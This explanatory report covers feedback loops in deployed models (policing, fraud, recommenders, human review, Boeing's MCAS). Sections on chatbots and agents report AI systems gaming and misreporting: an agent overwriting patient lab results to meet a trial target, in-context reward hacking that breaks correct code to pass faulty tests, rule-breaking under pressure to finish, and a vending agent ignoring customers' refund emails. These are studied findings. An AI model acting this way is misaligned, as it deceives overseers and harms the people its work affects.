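The convergence result assumes that engineers retrain each model only on data collected while the previous model was in use. But police records accumulate, so data from old patrols continues to influence new predictions. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this with an urn of coloured balls.

One officer covers two districts, A and B. An urn holds a red ball for each crime on record in A and a black ball for each one in B. Every morning the officer draws a ball, visits the matching district and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime there, the officer adds another ball of that colour.

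Suppose that crime is equally common in both districts, but the records start with two crimes in A and one in B. The officer visits A on two days out of three, and so finds twice as much crime there. After the next recorded crime, the count is 3 to 1 with probability 2/3, or 2 to 2 with probability 1/3. A's expected share of the records is then

(2/3 × 3/4) + (1/3 × 1/2) = 2/3,

exactly what it was before. New records keep arriving, but they never correct the original imbalance.

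In any single run of the urn, district A's share of patrols drifts up or down and then settles. Ensign and colleagues show that the final share is a random draw from a beta distribution whose two parameters are the starting counts. With counts of 2 and 1, district A has a 75% chance of ending up with more than half of the patrols and a 19% chance of getting more than 90% of them. If the records start at 600 and 400 instead, A's share has about a 95% chance of settling between 57% and 63%. A bias in a long record therefore persists almost unchanged. On average, though, the loop preserves the starting imbalance without enlarging it.

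The feedback loop enlarges real differences in crime rates. If a visit finds crime 10% of the time in area A and 11% in area B, the officer eventually spends all their time in B. This takes a very long time because the rates are so close. The number of records from A grows roughly as the number from B raised to the power 10/11, so B's records must increase about 2,000-fold to halve the ratio of A's records to B's. The shift is faster when the rates are further apart.

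Ensign and colleagues propose a correction that changes only the records the program receives. When the officer finds a crime in one district, the program keeps the record with a probability equal to the other district's share of patrols. If A gets 90% of the patrols, the program keeps 10% of the crimes found in A and 90% of those found in B. With equal crime, both districts then add records at the same rate (0.9 × 0.1 and 0.1 × 0.9), and the imbalance fades. But at those shares, the program discards 82% of the crimes the officer finds. Giving each crime a weight that falls as patrols in its district rise would serve the same purpose without discarding any records.

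They tested the idea with drug-crime records and estimates of drug use from Oakland, California. Of the two districts with the most records, the busier one should have received 56.7% of the patrols. The uncorrected urn eventually sent every patrol there, while the corrected one came close to the right share. They also simulated PredPol, a commercial program that treats crimes like earthquakes with aftershocks. Its allocations varied wildly from run to run. With the corrected records, they were still noisy but fluctuated around the right value.

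Including crimes that residents report reduces the error, because these reports don't depend on where the police go, but Ensign and colleagues stress that they can't remove it entirely. If reports and police discoveries count equally, their formula puts the busier Oakland district's share at about 60%, only three points too high. That result assumes that residents everywhere report crime at the same rate, but reporting rates vary.

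### Evidence from real police data

Much of the case for runaway feedback loops comes from simulations. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) reviews several and adds one for Baltimore. In a study of Kent, PredPol created clear hotspots within 48 simulated days even when crime was spread evenly at random, but not when the researchers removed the feedback. Semsar and colleagues point out that police in that study could visit only ten areas at a time, so scarce patrols may have caused the hotspots as much as the model did.

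One simulation used real crime records to compare PredPol with hot spots policing, an older method that sends officers wherever simple statistics show the most crime. Both methods developed biased loops. Over 300 simulated days, predictive policing was fairer on average and more accurate, but its bias grew faster, so it might do worse over a longer period. Models trained on all crimes from 2018 and 2019 shifted patrols towards White neighbourhoods, the opposite of what earlier work had suggested. The direction of a loop evidently depends on the city and its records.

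Evidence from deployments is thinner. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) cites an investigation by the news outlet The Markup, which found that PredPol's real predictions were often orders of magnitude higher in neighbourhoods that weren't mostly white. Differences in crime or biased records could cause this disparity without a feedback loop.

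By contrast, a randomised trial in Los Angeles found no significant racial difference in arrests between days when an algorithm chose 20 areas to patrol and days when human analysts did. As Semsar and colleagues note, the trial didn't examine whether patrols became more concentrated after long use. It also compared the algorithm with analysts, whose choices may also have been subject to feedback loops. Neither the trial nor the investigation followed real patrols and records through many rounds of retraining, which would be needed to settle the question.

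Training crime-prediction models on victims' reports instead of police discoveries may remove the feedback loop but still leave them biased. In a simulation of Bogotá that Semsar and colleagues describe, the models predicted too few hotspots in districts where victims rarely reported crimes to the police.

### Blocked payments and missing labels

A fraud classifier's feedback problem is mostly missing information. Engineers label past payments with the correct answer, "fraud" or "legitimate". For payments the bank let through, the label depends on whether the customer eventually complained, but nobody finds out whether a blocked payment was fraudulent.

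Suppose the example bank's classifier flags 5,895 payments in a day, 900 of them fraudulent, and the bank blocks them all. The bank approves the other 994,105, which include 100 frauds. When engineers retrain the classifier, they have to decide how to treat the blocked payments, and both of the obvious choices cause problems.

If they leave out the blocked payments, the training set loses the 900 frauds that the classifier could recognise, and fraud appears to make up 0.01% of the data, a tenth of the true rate. The new model may therefore fail to flag similar payments. The bank would then approve them, customers would complain, and the next model would learn to flag them again. Like the navigation app, the classifier could alternate between two kinds of mistake.

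If the engineers label every blocked payment as fraud, the data contain 5,995 "frauds", of which only 1,000 are real, and the classifier learns from its own false alarms. In *Prisoners of Their Own Devices*, Pombal, Saleiro and colleagues (2022) describe this labelling as common practice and simulate its effects using more than 500,000 online applications for bank accounts. At each of four time steps, they set the threshold so that the system would appear to reject 5% of honest applicants. By the last step, it was actually rejecting 30% of honest older applicants, up from about 8% at the start. The gap between older and younger applicants still tended to widen when each group had its own threshold, because the thresholds relied on the same false labels.

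Pombal and colleagues found another kind of feedback, in which fraudsters changed their behaviour to avoid detection. The detection models relied so heavily on two especially useful clues that they failed to learn other patterns in the data. When the fraudsters stopped leaving those clues, the models did worse than models trained without them.

*Dual-Stream LLM-Guided Reward Design for Reject-Inference-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a training set at eBay with 3.91 million blocked payments and 2.06 million approved ones. Older methods estimate the missing labels for blocked payments statistically or let a model fill them in. The eBay researchers instead had a language model write the scoring rule that trains the fraud system, including a part for blocked payments. At a setting that caught 80% of fraud by value, 55% of the money the system stopped was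 fraudulent, compared with 50% for a version trained only on approved payments. At a setting that caught 90%, the new system was also better over the whole test period, but worse in three of the four months.

The rule judges a blocked payment mainly by the score from a newer fraud model. Qu and colleagues say that essentially all such models learn from approved payments only, so the newer score may have the same blind spot. Their test can't reveal this, since the true labels of blocked payments are still missing.

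A more direct remedy is to approve a few flagged payments at random. If the example bank released 1% of them, it would let through about 59 payments a day, including nine frauds that would cost it $1,800 in total. It would get true labels for a random sample of flagged payments, and could count each one as 100 payments when retraining. The same weighting method would repair the police records. Within weeks, the bank would also learn how few of its flags are correct. Banks have tended to select payments by risk instead. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) describes investigators who can contact only a few cardholders a day and choose those with the riskiest payments, so they learn little about any others.

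### Learners that gain by shifting their own inputs

In the cases so far, models change their data by accident. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) asked when training would favour a model because it changes its data. They use the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for any change in inputs that an algorithm causes. A recommender that has to predict users' clicks can improve by predicting better, but also by making its users more predictable, for instance by driving away people with unusual tastes.

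In one of their tests, a program predicts two numbers that vary randomly around zero, so the best guess for each is zero. But if the program guesses more than 0.5 for one number, the other stops varying at the next step and becomes easy to predict. A program trained in the ordinary way kept guessing close to zero, because training rewarded only the accuracy of its current guess and the benefit of a bad guess came later.

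Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a program side by side and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. With large populations, the programs often learned to make the bad guess. The goal was still accuracy, but the new method of choosing between copies favoured those whose earlier bad guesses had made their current task easier. In another test, a program chose between a small reward now and a larger one at the next step, while its training counted only the immediate reward. A program trained with a standard learning method, without competing copies, still chose the later reward most of the time in three of five runs.

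Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping, which moves copies of a model between separate environments so that when one copy gives up reward for a later gain, a different copy receives the gain. This worked well in simple tests but not in a simulated news service. There, population-based training raised accuracy sooner, but it also changed the mix of users faster and shifted their interests further. The extra shift appeared only in models that were more than 60% accurate, so a test of weaker models would have missed it. The researchers had built the simulation so that articles changed users' interests. The result shows what selection does under that assumption and is not evidence that real users are as malleable.

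The mechanism does not require the model to plan, and it could apply to a fraud classifier. Suppose the example bank runs several versions of the classifier, labels every blocked payment as fraud and keeps the version with the best results. A version that blocks far too many payments will appear to have blocked no legitimate ones, and the bank will choose it.

### Recommenders and chatbots that learn from their users

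*A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) reports simulations suggesting that feedback loops concentrate purchases on fewer items with most types of recommender. Some types also made customers more alike, but others preserved their differences. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) argues that researchers need to follow such systems over time, because a one-time test misses effects that build up through retraining.

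Chatbots can now learn from their users in a similar way. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a version of Meta's chatbot partly on the heart-shaped "Love" reactions that users leave on about 0.1% of its messages. They first trained a model to predict these reactions, then rewarded the chatbot for replies that the model rated likely to receive one, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, giving the predicted reactions a modest weight in training increased real ones by 9.7%, and a heavier weight increased them by 28%.

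Some of the increase came with drawbacks. The chatbot's tone became bubblier, and strong optimisation produced repetitive endings such as "Bye! Sending Love!". Scores for helpfulness and safety fell. Users rarely give Love reactions to refusals, so the prediction model sometimes penalised the chatbot for correctly refusing a request. Han and colleagues preferred the modest weight, which kept most of the helpfulness. They chose Love reactions partly because users who gave more of them were more likely to return.

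In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models on the choices of simulated customers, voters and social media users. With one training method, the Qwen model's posts won 57.5% of contests against those of its untrained version, while the share containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. Most of the study's other measures of harmful content also rose. But the same training reduced disinformation in a Llama model's social media posts from 7.8% to 5.5% and made them slightly more popular, so greater popularity evidently doesn't always require more disinformation. The simulated audiences were language models, but real people also preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches, in 56% of 925 comparisons.

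### Language models that pursue a target

A language model can also be part of a feedback loop while its parameters stay fixed, because the result of each tool call becomes part of its next input. *COBALT* (2026), a paper on models that write code, cites 2024 work by Pan and others on "in-context reward hacking", in which a model exploits vague or faulty feedback during a task and departs from the behaviour it learned in training. *COBALT* studies this with incorrect software tests, so a model that has written a correct program must either keep it or break it to pass the tests.

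*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models in 40 simulated workplaces, giving them a command line and a measurable target. In one, an agent had to invite at least 50 eligible patients to a medical trial. Only 30 qualified, and another 25 had a laboratory result just above the limit. MiniMax-M2.7 treated these 25 results as errors, without evidence, and overwrote them all. This changed the data used to measure its success, as happens when a classifier learns from its own false alarms.

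Claude Opus 4.7 committed no such violations in 80 runs, while GPT-5.5 committed them in 21% of runs and Grok 4.20 in 63%. Newer models have since replaced these. Li and colleagues designed the scenarios so that the target conflicted with the rules, and they warn that the percentages don't show how often real incidents occur. The differences between models are more informative, because they show that pressure to meet a target doesn't always lead to falsification.

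A later paper, *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), measured how pressing agents to keep working affects rule-breaking. It gave 12 open models office tasks that no agent could complete without breaking a rule. In one condition, an agent could stop at any time. In the other, its instructions told it to finish, and the software sent it back to work up to six times if it stopped early. The second condition raised violations from 32.2% to 43.6% of runs when the rule was in company documents, and from 4.7% to 8.5% when the user had stated it directly.

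Repetition explains only part of the increase. Half of the additional violations occurred before the software had sent the agent back, so the initial instruction to finish was enough to cause them. In a sample of runs that Lee and colleagues examined more closely, the agent most often committed a violation by trying an emergency option after the normal procedure had failed. That does fit a loop, since the failed attempt led to the forbidden one.

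Longer simulations also give mixed results. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a benchmark of the same name, in which a model runs a vending-machine business for a simulated year. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports on six runs of a competitive version, in which Claude Opus 5 paid customers $8.54 in refunds. In one run it reasoned that ignoring their emails would save money and carried no clear penalty. GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won, so ignoring customers wasn't necessary for success.

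### Harmless and self-correcting loops

Some systems predict an outcome so that someone can prevent it. Krueger and colleagues give the example of a collision alarm. If the driver brakes in time, the predicted crash doesn't happen.

When an alarm prevents a crash, the resulting data can mislead the next model. If engineers label the scene "no crash" and retrain the alarm on it, the alarm may learn to classify similar scenes as safe. Krueger and colleagues cite a medical case in which patients with asthma appeared to be at lower risk from pneumonia because doctors had treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used this prediction to give them less care would have withdrawn the treatment that lowered their risk.

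Feedback loops tend to correct themselves when the model receives new information that doesn't depend on its past choices. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) draws on a field experiment to describe how an intervention made a recommender take in new data about its users, so that it could correct wrong estimates of their preferences and break out of a pattern of poor recommendations. Residents' crime reports and randomly approved payments serve the same purpose.

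The action taken on a prediction can also determine whether a loop is harmful. If the example bank holds a flagged payment for a short check instead of blocking it, the check supplies the missing label, and the next classifier can learn from the false alarms. This works only if the person checking the payment judges it independently of the score.

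## Human review between output and action

Many companies put a person between a model's output and the action it would trigger. If the example bank's classifier only recommends a freeze, and an employee has to click "approve" to carry it out, the bank can describe the classifier as mere decision support. On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, the classifier would affect the world only through people. Some laws also treat a decision differently when a person takes part in it.

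The description fits only if the employee rejects some flags, and the right ones. An employee who approves every flag locks out, after a slight delay, the same 4,995 honest customers a day as an automatic freeze would.

### Approving and supervising

Hoffmann distinguishes people "in the loop", who must approve each action before it happens, from people "on the loop", who watch the system act by itself and can step in. If the bank's reviewer falls asleep, an approval system freezes no accounts, while a supervised one keeps freezing about one every 15 seconds.

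*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds a third arrangement, "over the loop", in which people review results in aggregate. Reviewers can handle large volumes this way, but they discover harm to any one person late.

Supervising an automated system is hard because people are bad at watching passively for long periods. Hoffmann cites investigations by the US road safety regulator into cars with driver assistance. In many crashes, the software handed control back to the driver less than a second before impact. The driver was formally in charge throughout but had no time to react.

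Reviewers of either kind see only what the pipeline sends them. The 100 frauds a day that the example classifier misses never reach the bank's employees, so even perfect reviewers could correct only the false alarms. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a paper on AI in public services, argues for this reason that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers, as well as on the reviewers' competence.

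### Time for each decision

Suppose ten reviewers share the bank's 5,895 daily flags and each works eight hours without a break. Each reviewer gets about 590 flags and has about 49 seconds for each one. In that time the reviewer has to open the case, look at the customer's history, make a decision and record it. Giving each flag four minutes would take about 50 reviewers.

Even four minutes can be too short for a human to review a case properly. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, studied debt cases in Los Angeles in which the creditor asks to win because the defendant never responded. The court's attorneys spend an average of four minutes per case checking more than a dozen legal requirements, in files that average about 55 pages. Law students the researchers had trained to check the same requirements took 14.1 minutes.

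The researchers then audited 188 cases that the creditor had won. In 4% of them, a major defect should have prevented the judgment. Another 10% contained inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount awarded, and 32% had errors that the creditor should have corrected before judgment. No AI was involved in those decisions, so the errors show that hurried reviewers miss things even without automation bias.

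### Automation bias and anchoring

Bengio and colleagues define automation bias as a tendency to rely too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. It can lead people to follow wrong advice or to overlook a problem because the system didn't flag it. Anchoring is a tendency to stay close to the first figure one sees. A reviewer who would have put the chance of fraud at 20% might say 60% after seeing a model's score of 0.9, disagreeing with the model but still being influenced by it.

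The timing in an experiment by Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), reported in *Bias in the Loop*, closely matches the bank's. They asked 2,784 people, recruited online, to check ten carbon emission figures against tables in company reports, and told them that an AI had extracted the figures. The researchers had actually prepared the figures themselves to control the errors. They used the first three to vary people's first impression of the AI and measured performance on the other seven, four of which were wrong. People spent an average of 48 seconds on each of these.

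The reviewers caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits, and about 77% of figures that came from the wrong year or category. When spotting the error required understanding the rules for what counts as an emission, they caught only 31%.

A bonus for the most accurate 10% of participants made no meaningful difference, and neither did the quality of the first three figures. People who were sceptical of AI did better than those who liked it. Half the participants had to supply the correct value whenever they rejected a figure, and they rejected fewer figures than the others did, both right and wrong. They were 68% accurate, compared with 66% for the others, but the difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for other factors.

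Everyone in the experiment saw a suggested figure, so the results can't separate automation bias from the difficulty of the task. People might have misapplied the emission rules just as often without a suggestion. The catch rates are still useful as rough inputs for the bank. The table assumes that reviewers catch a given share of the wrong flags and never release a real fraud, and it leaves out the reviewers' wages.

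| Wrong flags caught | Honest customers frozen per day | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4,995 | $1,518,500 |
| 31% | 3,447 | $1,054,000 |
| 82% | 899 | $289,700 |
| 95% | 250 | $94,900 |

With no fraud detection, the bank would lose $200,000 a day, so its reviewers have to catch about 88% of the classifier's false alarms before the freezes leave it better off. Even reviewers who caught 80% would leave the bank worse off than if it had no classifier.

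*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) compared people with and without AI help on 122 questions on which a model had low confidence, the kind that a pipeline would normally pass to a person. The model was wrong on 76 of them. Seeing the model's top two answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points where the model was right. Where it was wrong, the gain was 5.3 points, which could easily be chance. The help did no measurable harm, but people adopted wrong AI answers more often than not, on the questions where their own judgement mattered most.

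### Experts and real decisions

Most of these participants had no stake in the answers. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that reported automation bias and four that didn't. The four that didn't had all tested experts on tasks that matched their real work. When studies of this kind did find automation bias, it was much weaker. Five of the nine studies that found it had used workers from an online marketplace, who earn more by finishing quickly.

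Judges are a useful comparison because they have expertise and the power to overrule a tool's recommendations. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, describes a study in which judges followed a risk tool's recommendations 70% of the time, and several others in which they often overrode an algorithm. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a study in which Kentucky judges adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations, then gradually returned to their old habits.

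Expert reviewers don't simply approve whatever the system produces, but an override is only useful if it is right. *Man and machine* describes an experiment in which people with an algorithm's advice predicted more accurately than people without it, but still did significantly worse than the algorithm alone. Some judges do outperform the algorithm. To find out whether its own reviewers help, a bank would need the true outcomes for a sample of cases, because how often reviewers overrule the classifier doesn't show who was right.

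Researchers have less evidence about people who supervise AI agents. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most work on oversight is either conceptual or based on controlled studies of artificial checking tasks.

### Voice recognition in English tests

In February 2014, a BBC documentary exposed organised cheating in English tests for UK visas. The testing organisation ETS then used voice recognition software to find people who had taken the speaking test for several candidates. Hoffmann presents the case as a striking failure of human oversight. In her account, the software flagged 97% of recordings, and two reviewers had to agree before a test counted as invalid. Although the flag rate was obviously abnormal, the reviewers classed more than half of the flagged recordings as invalid and the rest as questionable. Hoffmann thinks automation bias and anchoring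 probably influenced them.

The National Audit Office's *Investigation into the response to cheating in English language tests* (2019) gives different figures.

| Stage | Tests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Taken in the UK and overseas, 2011–2014 | 66,471 | |
| Flagged by the software | 58,464 | 88% of all tests |
| Flags confirmed by the listeners | 33,735 | 58% of flags |
| Flags with at least some doubt | 24,729 | 42% of flags |
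| Final result "invalid", UK | 33,663 | 58% of UK tests |
| Final result "questionable", UK | 22,476 | 39% of UK tests |
| Cleared, UK | 2,222 | 4% of UK tests |

The 97% is the share of UK tests that ended up invalid or questionable after the listeners had finished and ETS had adjusted some results to fit the pattern at each test centre. It seems to be the sum of two rounded percentages, as the counts give 96%. The software flagged 88%, and ETS cleared some tests.

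The listeners rejected 42% of the software's matches, so it is unlikely that they accepted its output blindly. The high flag rate doesn't necessarily mean the software was faulty either, because some test centres were running the fraud themselves. In *DK and RK* (2022), the Upper Tribunal called the voice recognition process "clearly and overwhelmingly reliable". It put false positives at 1%, or possibly 3%, which would be roughly 340 to 1,010 of the invalid UK results. The Home Office's *Educational Testing Service (ETS) casework instructions* cite a 2024 ruling that again found the department's evidence enough to require an answer from the accused.

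Earlier estimates varied far more. In 2015, an expert for the National Union of Students suggested that the software could be wrong in up to 20% of cases and human listeners in up to 30%. A year later, the Home Office's expert put the combined error well below 1%. The National Audit Office points out that neither expert had all the information he wanted, and that ETS had run no pilot or control group for this test.

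A listener's doubt rarely cleared anyone, which was a weakness in the human review regardless of the listeners' psychology. The listeners must have doubted at least 16,716 UK tests, even if all 8,013 overseas tests were among the doubtful ones, but ETS cleared only 2,222. ETS could class a test as questionable because the centre had many invalid results. People with questionable results kept their visas, but had to take another test and attend an interview to extend them.

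Nobody with relevant expertise checked the listeners' work before the government acted on it. For two years, the Home Office revoked the visas of people with invalid results wherever it could confirm their identity, without expert assurance that the method worked. Five officials had visited ETS and listened to a few recordings, but none had expertise in the technology. In WiredGov's *English language tests*, Parliament's Public Accounts Committee concluded that revoking visas before properly verifying the evidence had led to "injustice and hardship".

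The listeners therefore limited what the software could do, since tests they doubted were usually classed as questionable rather than invalid. But their doubt may not always have protected someone's visa. Judging by its lists, ETS classed 462 more tests as invalid than the listeners had confirmed, and the Home Office couldn't tell the National Audit Office how many results ETS had changed after the listeners' checks. The listeners' own mistakes went uncorrected. By March 2019, the government had forcibly removed 2,468 people who had taken the tests, though it may have had other reasons in some cases.

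### Penalties for overruling the model

A reviewer may also have good reason to follow a score they can see is wrong. NarxCare gives US doctors and pharmacists a score for each patient's risk of misusing or overdosing on opioids. Its maker says the score should inform decisions, not automate them. But according to Hoffmann, many states require doctors and pharmacists to consult the program before prescribing or supplying controlled drugs, and in some states the police can see the data without a warrant. Doctors who fear losing their licences rely heavily on the scores, and some patients with chronic pain struggle to get medicine they need.

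Hoffmann attributes an overall fall in prescriptions to this pressure. Other efforts to reduce opioid prescribing probably contributed, and she doesn't separate their effects from those of the pressure. The incentive to refuse is clear, though, because a doctor who prescribes despite a high score may have to defend that choice to a prosecutor, while the harm from a refusal usually falls on the patient.

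The threshold formula from the fraud example describes the doctor's position if we replace the organisation's costs with the consequences for the reviewer. Suppose a bank reviewer's manager treats releasing one real fraud as 20 times worse than confirming one wrong freeze. The reviewer is then safest confirming every flag with a probability of fraud above 1/21, or about 5%. The average flag has a probability of 15%, so the reviewer confirms it, although the bank's costs justify a freeze only above 60%. This decision doesn't come from bias, and more training wouldn't change it.

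A lawsuit makes a similar allegation about employees of the US insurer UnitedHealth. In November 2023, the families of two patients who had died sued the company in federal court in Minnesota over nH Predict, an algorithm that estimates how long someone will need care after leaving hospital. They allege that UnitedHealth used the estimates to stop paying for care that doctors considered necessary, and that it disciplined employees who departed from the estimates. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions and says it is a guide.

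The families also allege an error rate of 90%, based on the share of appeals that patients win. By their own estimate, only about 0.2% of patients appeal. These are probably the people with the strongest cases, so the figure is weak evidence about the other denials. In February 2025, the judge dismissed most of the claims but let two contract-related claims go ahead, over whether UnitedHealth broke a promise in its policy documents that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The ruling did not settle whether the allegations were true.

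### Where review helped

Worledge and colleagues also built an AI assistant for the Los Angeles court and tested it with 66 law students. For each legal requirement, the assistant suggested whether the case met it and highlighted the supporting passage or table in the original filing. Students with the assistant were 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9% faster than students without it. It helped most with requirements that involved searching long documents, where it cut errors by up to 62%.

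The researchers designed the highlighted passages to counter automation bias. Earlier studies had found that an AI's free-form explanations can make people rely on it more, even when it is wrong, whereas evidence that people can check for themselves can reduce this overreliance. *The Mitigating ‘Hidden’ AI Risks Toolkit* (2025), a guide from the UK government's Government Communications, illustrates the weakness of free-form explanations with an imaginary hiring manager called Sarah. An AI tool gives her a score and a short rationale for each job application. Both sound plausible, so she changes nothing, although she could not tell from the rationale if the score were wrong.

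The students had more time and resources than court staff do. Worledge and colleagues consider this a conservative test, presumably because unaided reviewers also do better with more time. But checking a highlighted passage takes time too, so it is unclear how much of the benefit would remain with four minutes per case.

The government toolkit's conditions for effective review include time, relevant expertise, and enough authority or security to challenge the AI. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends training reviewers on cases where the model is known to be wrong, and ensuring that speed targets don't make overruling the model a career risk.

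The example bank could meet several of these conditions by asking customers about flagged payments, which would be cheaper than hiring 40 more reviewers. Customers know whether they made a payment, while a reviewer who sees only the payment details and the score has little information beyond what the classifier used. Suppose the bank holds each flagged payment and texts the customer, and 80% reply. The ten reviewers would then have 1,179 flags left, with about four minutes for each, and could phone those customers. A thief who has stolen the customer's phone could answer the text, so the bank would still need to send some confirmed payments to a reviewer.

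## Whether assessing the nominal task misses the risk

Suppose someone at the example bank cites a test report on the fraud classifier as proof that freezing flagged accounts is safe. The report is accurate about how well the classifier flags fraud, but it can't support that conclusion because its writers never examined what a freeze does to a customer.

Task tests are still useful for assessing risk. The expected harm from a system is roughly the number of errors of each kind multiplied by the harm each one does. Tests measure the number of errors, while the deployment largely determines how much harm each one does. A wrong flag costs the bank 60 times as much when it triggers a freeze as when it triggers a hold, but calculating the daily cost of either requires knowing how many flags are wrong.

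### Three routes to the error

A sound test of the task can still give a false picture of the deployed system if it covers only one component, if it predates a change in what the system can do, or if nobody is responsible for the combined system.

Testing only the classifier leaves out the program that freezes accounts. Similarly, the reviewers of Chicago's gunshot alerts judged the noise but not the other calls waiting for officers, and a check of the Cline bot's repository permissions would have missed the cache. Those calls and the cache already existed, so a wider assessment could have found them.

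Even an assessment of the whole system can go out of date. The bank's would if an engineer later made the classifier's flags trigger a freeze, and the classifier's own figures would not show that the system needed testing again.

Even complete and current assessments of every part can miss a risk that comes from how the parts interact. Suppose the fraud team correctly reports 4,995 wrong freezes a day, and the support team correctly reports that it can lift 100 freezes an hour, or 2,400 a day. The backlog then grows by 2,595 customers a day, and after a week more than 18,000 honest customers are locked out. The assessments miss this because nobody had the job of comparing the two numbers.

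### How MCAS gained authority

In the well-documented case of the Boeing 737 MAX, assessment didn't keep up with the authority given to the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). MCAS was ordinary flight-control software with no learned model, so the case is evidence about how organisations reassess a narrow system, not about how AI behaves.

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and these tended to push its nose up when the wing met the air at a steep angle (a high angle of attack). MCAS countered this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, an adjustable surface on the tail, to bring the nose down. In *Aviation Safety and the Future of Boeing's 737 MAX*, Sumwalt (2019), chairman of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), told the US Senate that MCAS acted only when the autopilot was off, the wing flaps were up and a sensor's angle-of-attack reading was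 above a threshold.

According to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, Boeing originally limited MCAS to moving the stabiliser by 0.6 degrees, at high speeds and in conditions that airliners rarely meet. In March 2016, a year before the MAX was certified, test pilots found that the plane handled poorly near a stall at lower speeds. Boeing then let MCAS act at those speeds too and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees.

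Gates, Miletich and colleagues of The Seattle Times put the stabiliser's physical maximum at just under 5 degrees nose-down. The change therefore raised MCAS's limit from about an eighth of the available movement to about half. MCAS could also act repeatedly, moving the stabiliser again five seconds after pilots corrected it if the sensor still showed a steep angle.

Boeing had used a more limited MCAS on a military tanker. That version took readings from at least two angle-of-attack sensors, moved the stabiliser only once per activation, and let the pilot override it by pulling back on the controls. The MAX version relied on one sensor and had neither of the other limits.

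In October 2018, a false sensor reading triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and the same thing happened on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. MCAS had pushed the nose down in response to a reading of a steep angle, as it was designed to do.

### What Boeing reassessed

After the March 2016 change to MCAS, pilots re-evaluated its hazards in a simulator, according to an NTSB report attached to Sumwalt's testimony. Boeing kept classifying an unintended activation as "major", one level above "minor" and below "hazardous" and "catastrophic".

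That classification, "major", determined how much more analysis Boeing had to do, and it left a second sensor optional. KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, found that a higher classification would have required engineers to trace the effects of each component's failure. That analysis could have exposed the danger of relying on a single sensor.

The official accounts differ on what the simulator tests covered. The NTSB report says the tests included unintended operation up to MCAS's maximum authority, whereas KNKT says they never covered the stabiliser reaching 2.5 degrees. *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design* (Anchorage Daily News, 2019) quotes the Indonesian investigators as writing that Boeing had considered an activation of only three seconds, or up to 0.81 degrees.

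Both accounts could be true, judging by the stabiliser's speed. MCAS moved it by 0.27 degrees a second, according to *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), a study by the Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international team of aviation regulators. At that rate, the stabiliser moves 0.81 degrees in three seconds and takes about nine seconds to move the full 2.5 degrees. Boeing may have tested a command for the full movement on the assumption that a pilot would stop it after three seconds. On the two accident flights, the first automatic movements lasted ten and nine seconds.

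The three-second figure came from official guidance for test flights, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review team found no studies that supported it. A test pilot knows which failure is coming and how to respond, but an airline pilot on a routine flight doesn't. The hazard assessment assumed that the pilot would notice the problem and act in time, an assumption that fails in other kinds of human review too.

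The simulator tests also left out the cause of the failure, so even the updated assessment covered a component in isolation. Boeing moved the stabiliser directly instead of feeding MCAS a false sensor reading. On the real flights, the false reading also set off a stall warning that shook the control column, along with alerts about speed and altitude, and pilots had to identify the stabiliser problem among all of these.

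On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, another crew recovered from the same fault by switching off the stabiliser's electric motor, and landed safely. KNKT also found that a replacement sensor was misaligned by about 21 degrees and that the earlier crew's fault report was incomplete. Boeing's assessment was one of several causes, but a better assessment might have led to a design in which a single bad sensor mattered much less.

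### Who knew about the change

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certified the MAX, had incomplete information about MCAS. Gates and colleagues reported that the document Boeing originally gave the agency listed the 0.6-degree limit. Boeing told the House Transportation Committee that it had informed the FAA of the expanded operating range many times, and that FAA staff had observed the new version in test flights.

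Government staff involved in the flight tests knew about the changes to the 737 Max, but the engineers responsible for certifying it didn't, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max* (2020), which described a forthcoming inspector general's report. The Joint Authorities Technical Review similarly found that information about MCAS had gone to "disconnected groups" and that Boeing hadn't consistently updated its safety assessments.

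The FAA at first kept the right to approve the stabiliser's safety analysis, but in December 2016 it passed that responsibility to Boeing employees authorised to act on its behalf. The House Transportation Committee cites a government review that found the rules did not require an assessment of the whole system's operational risk.

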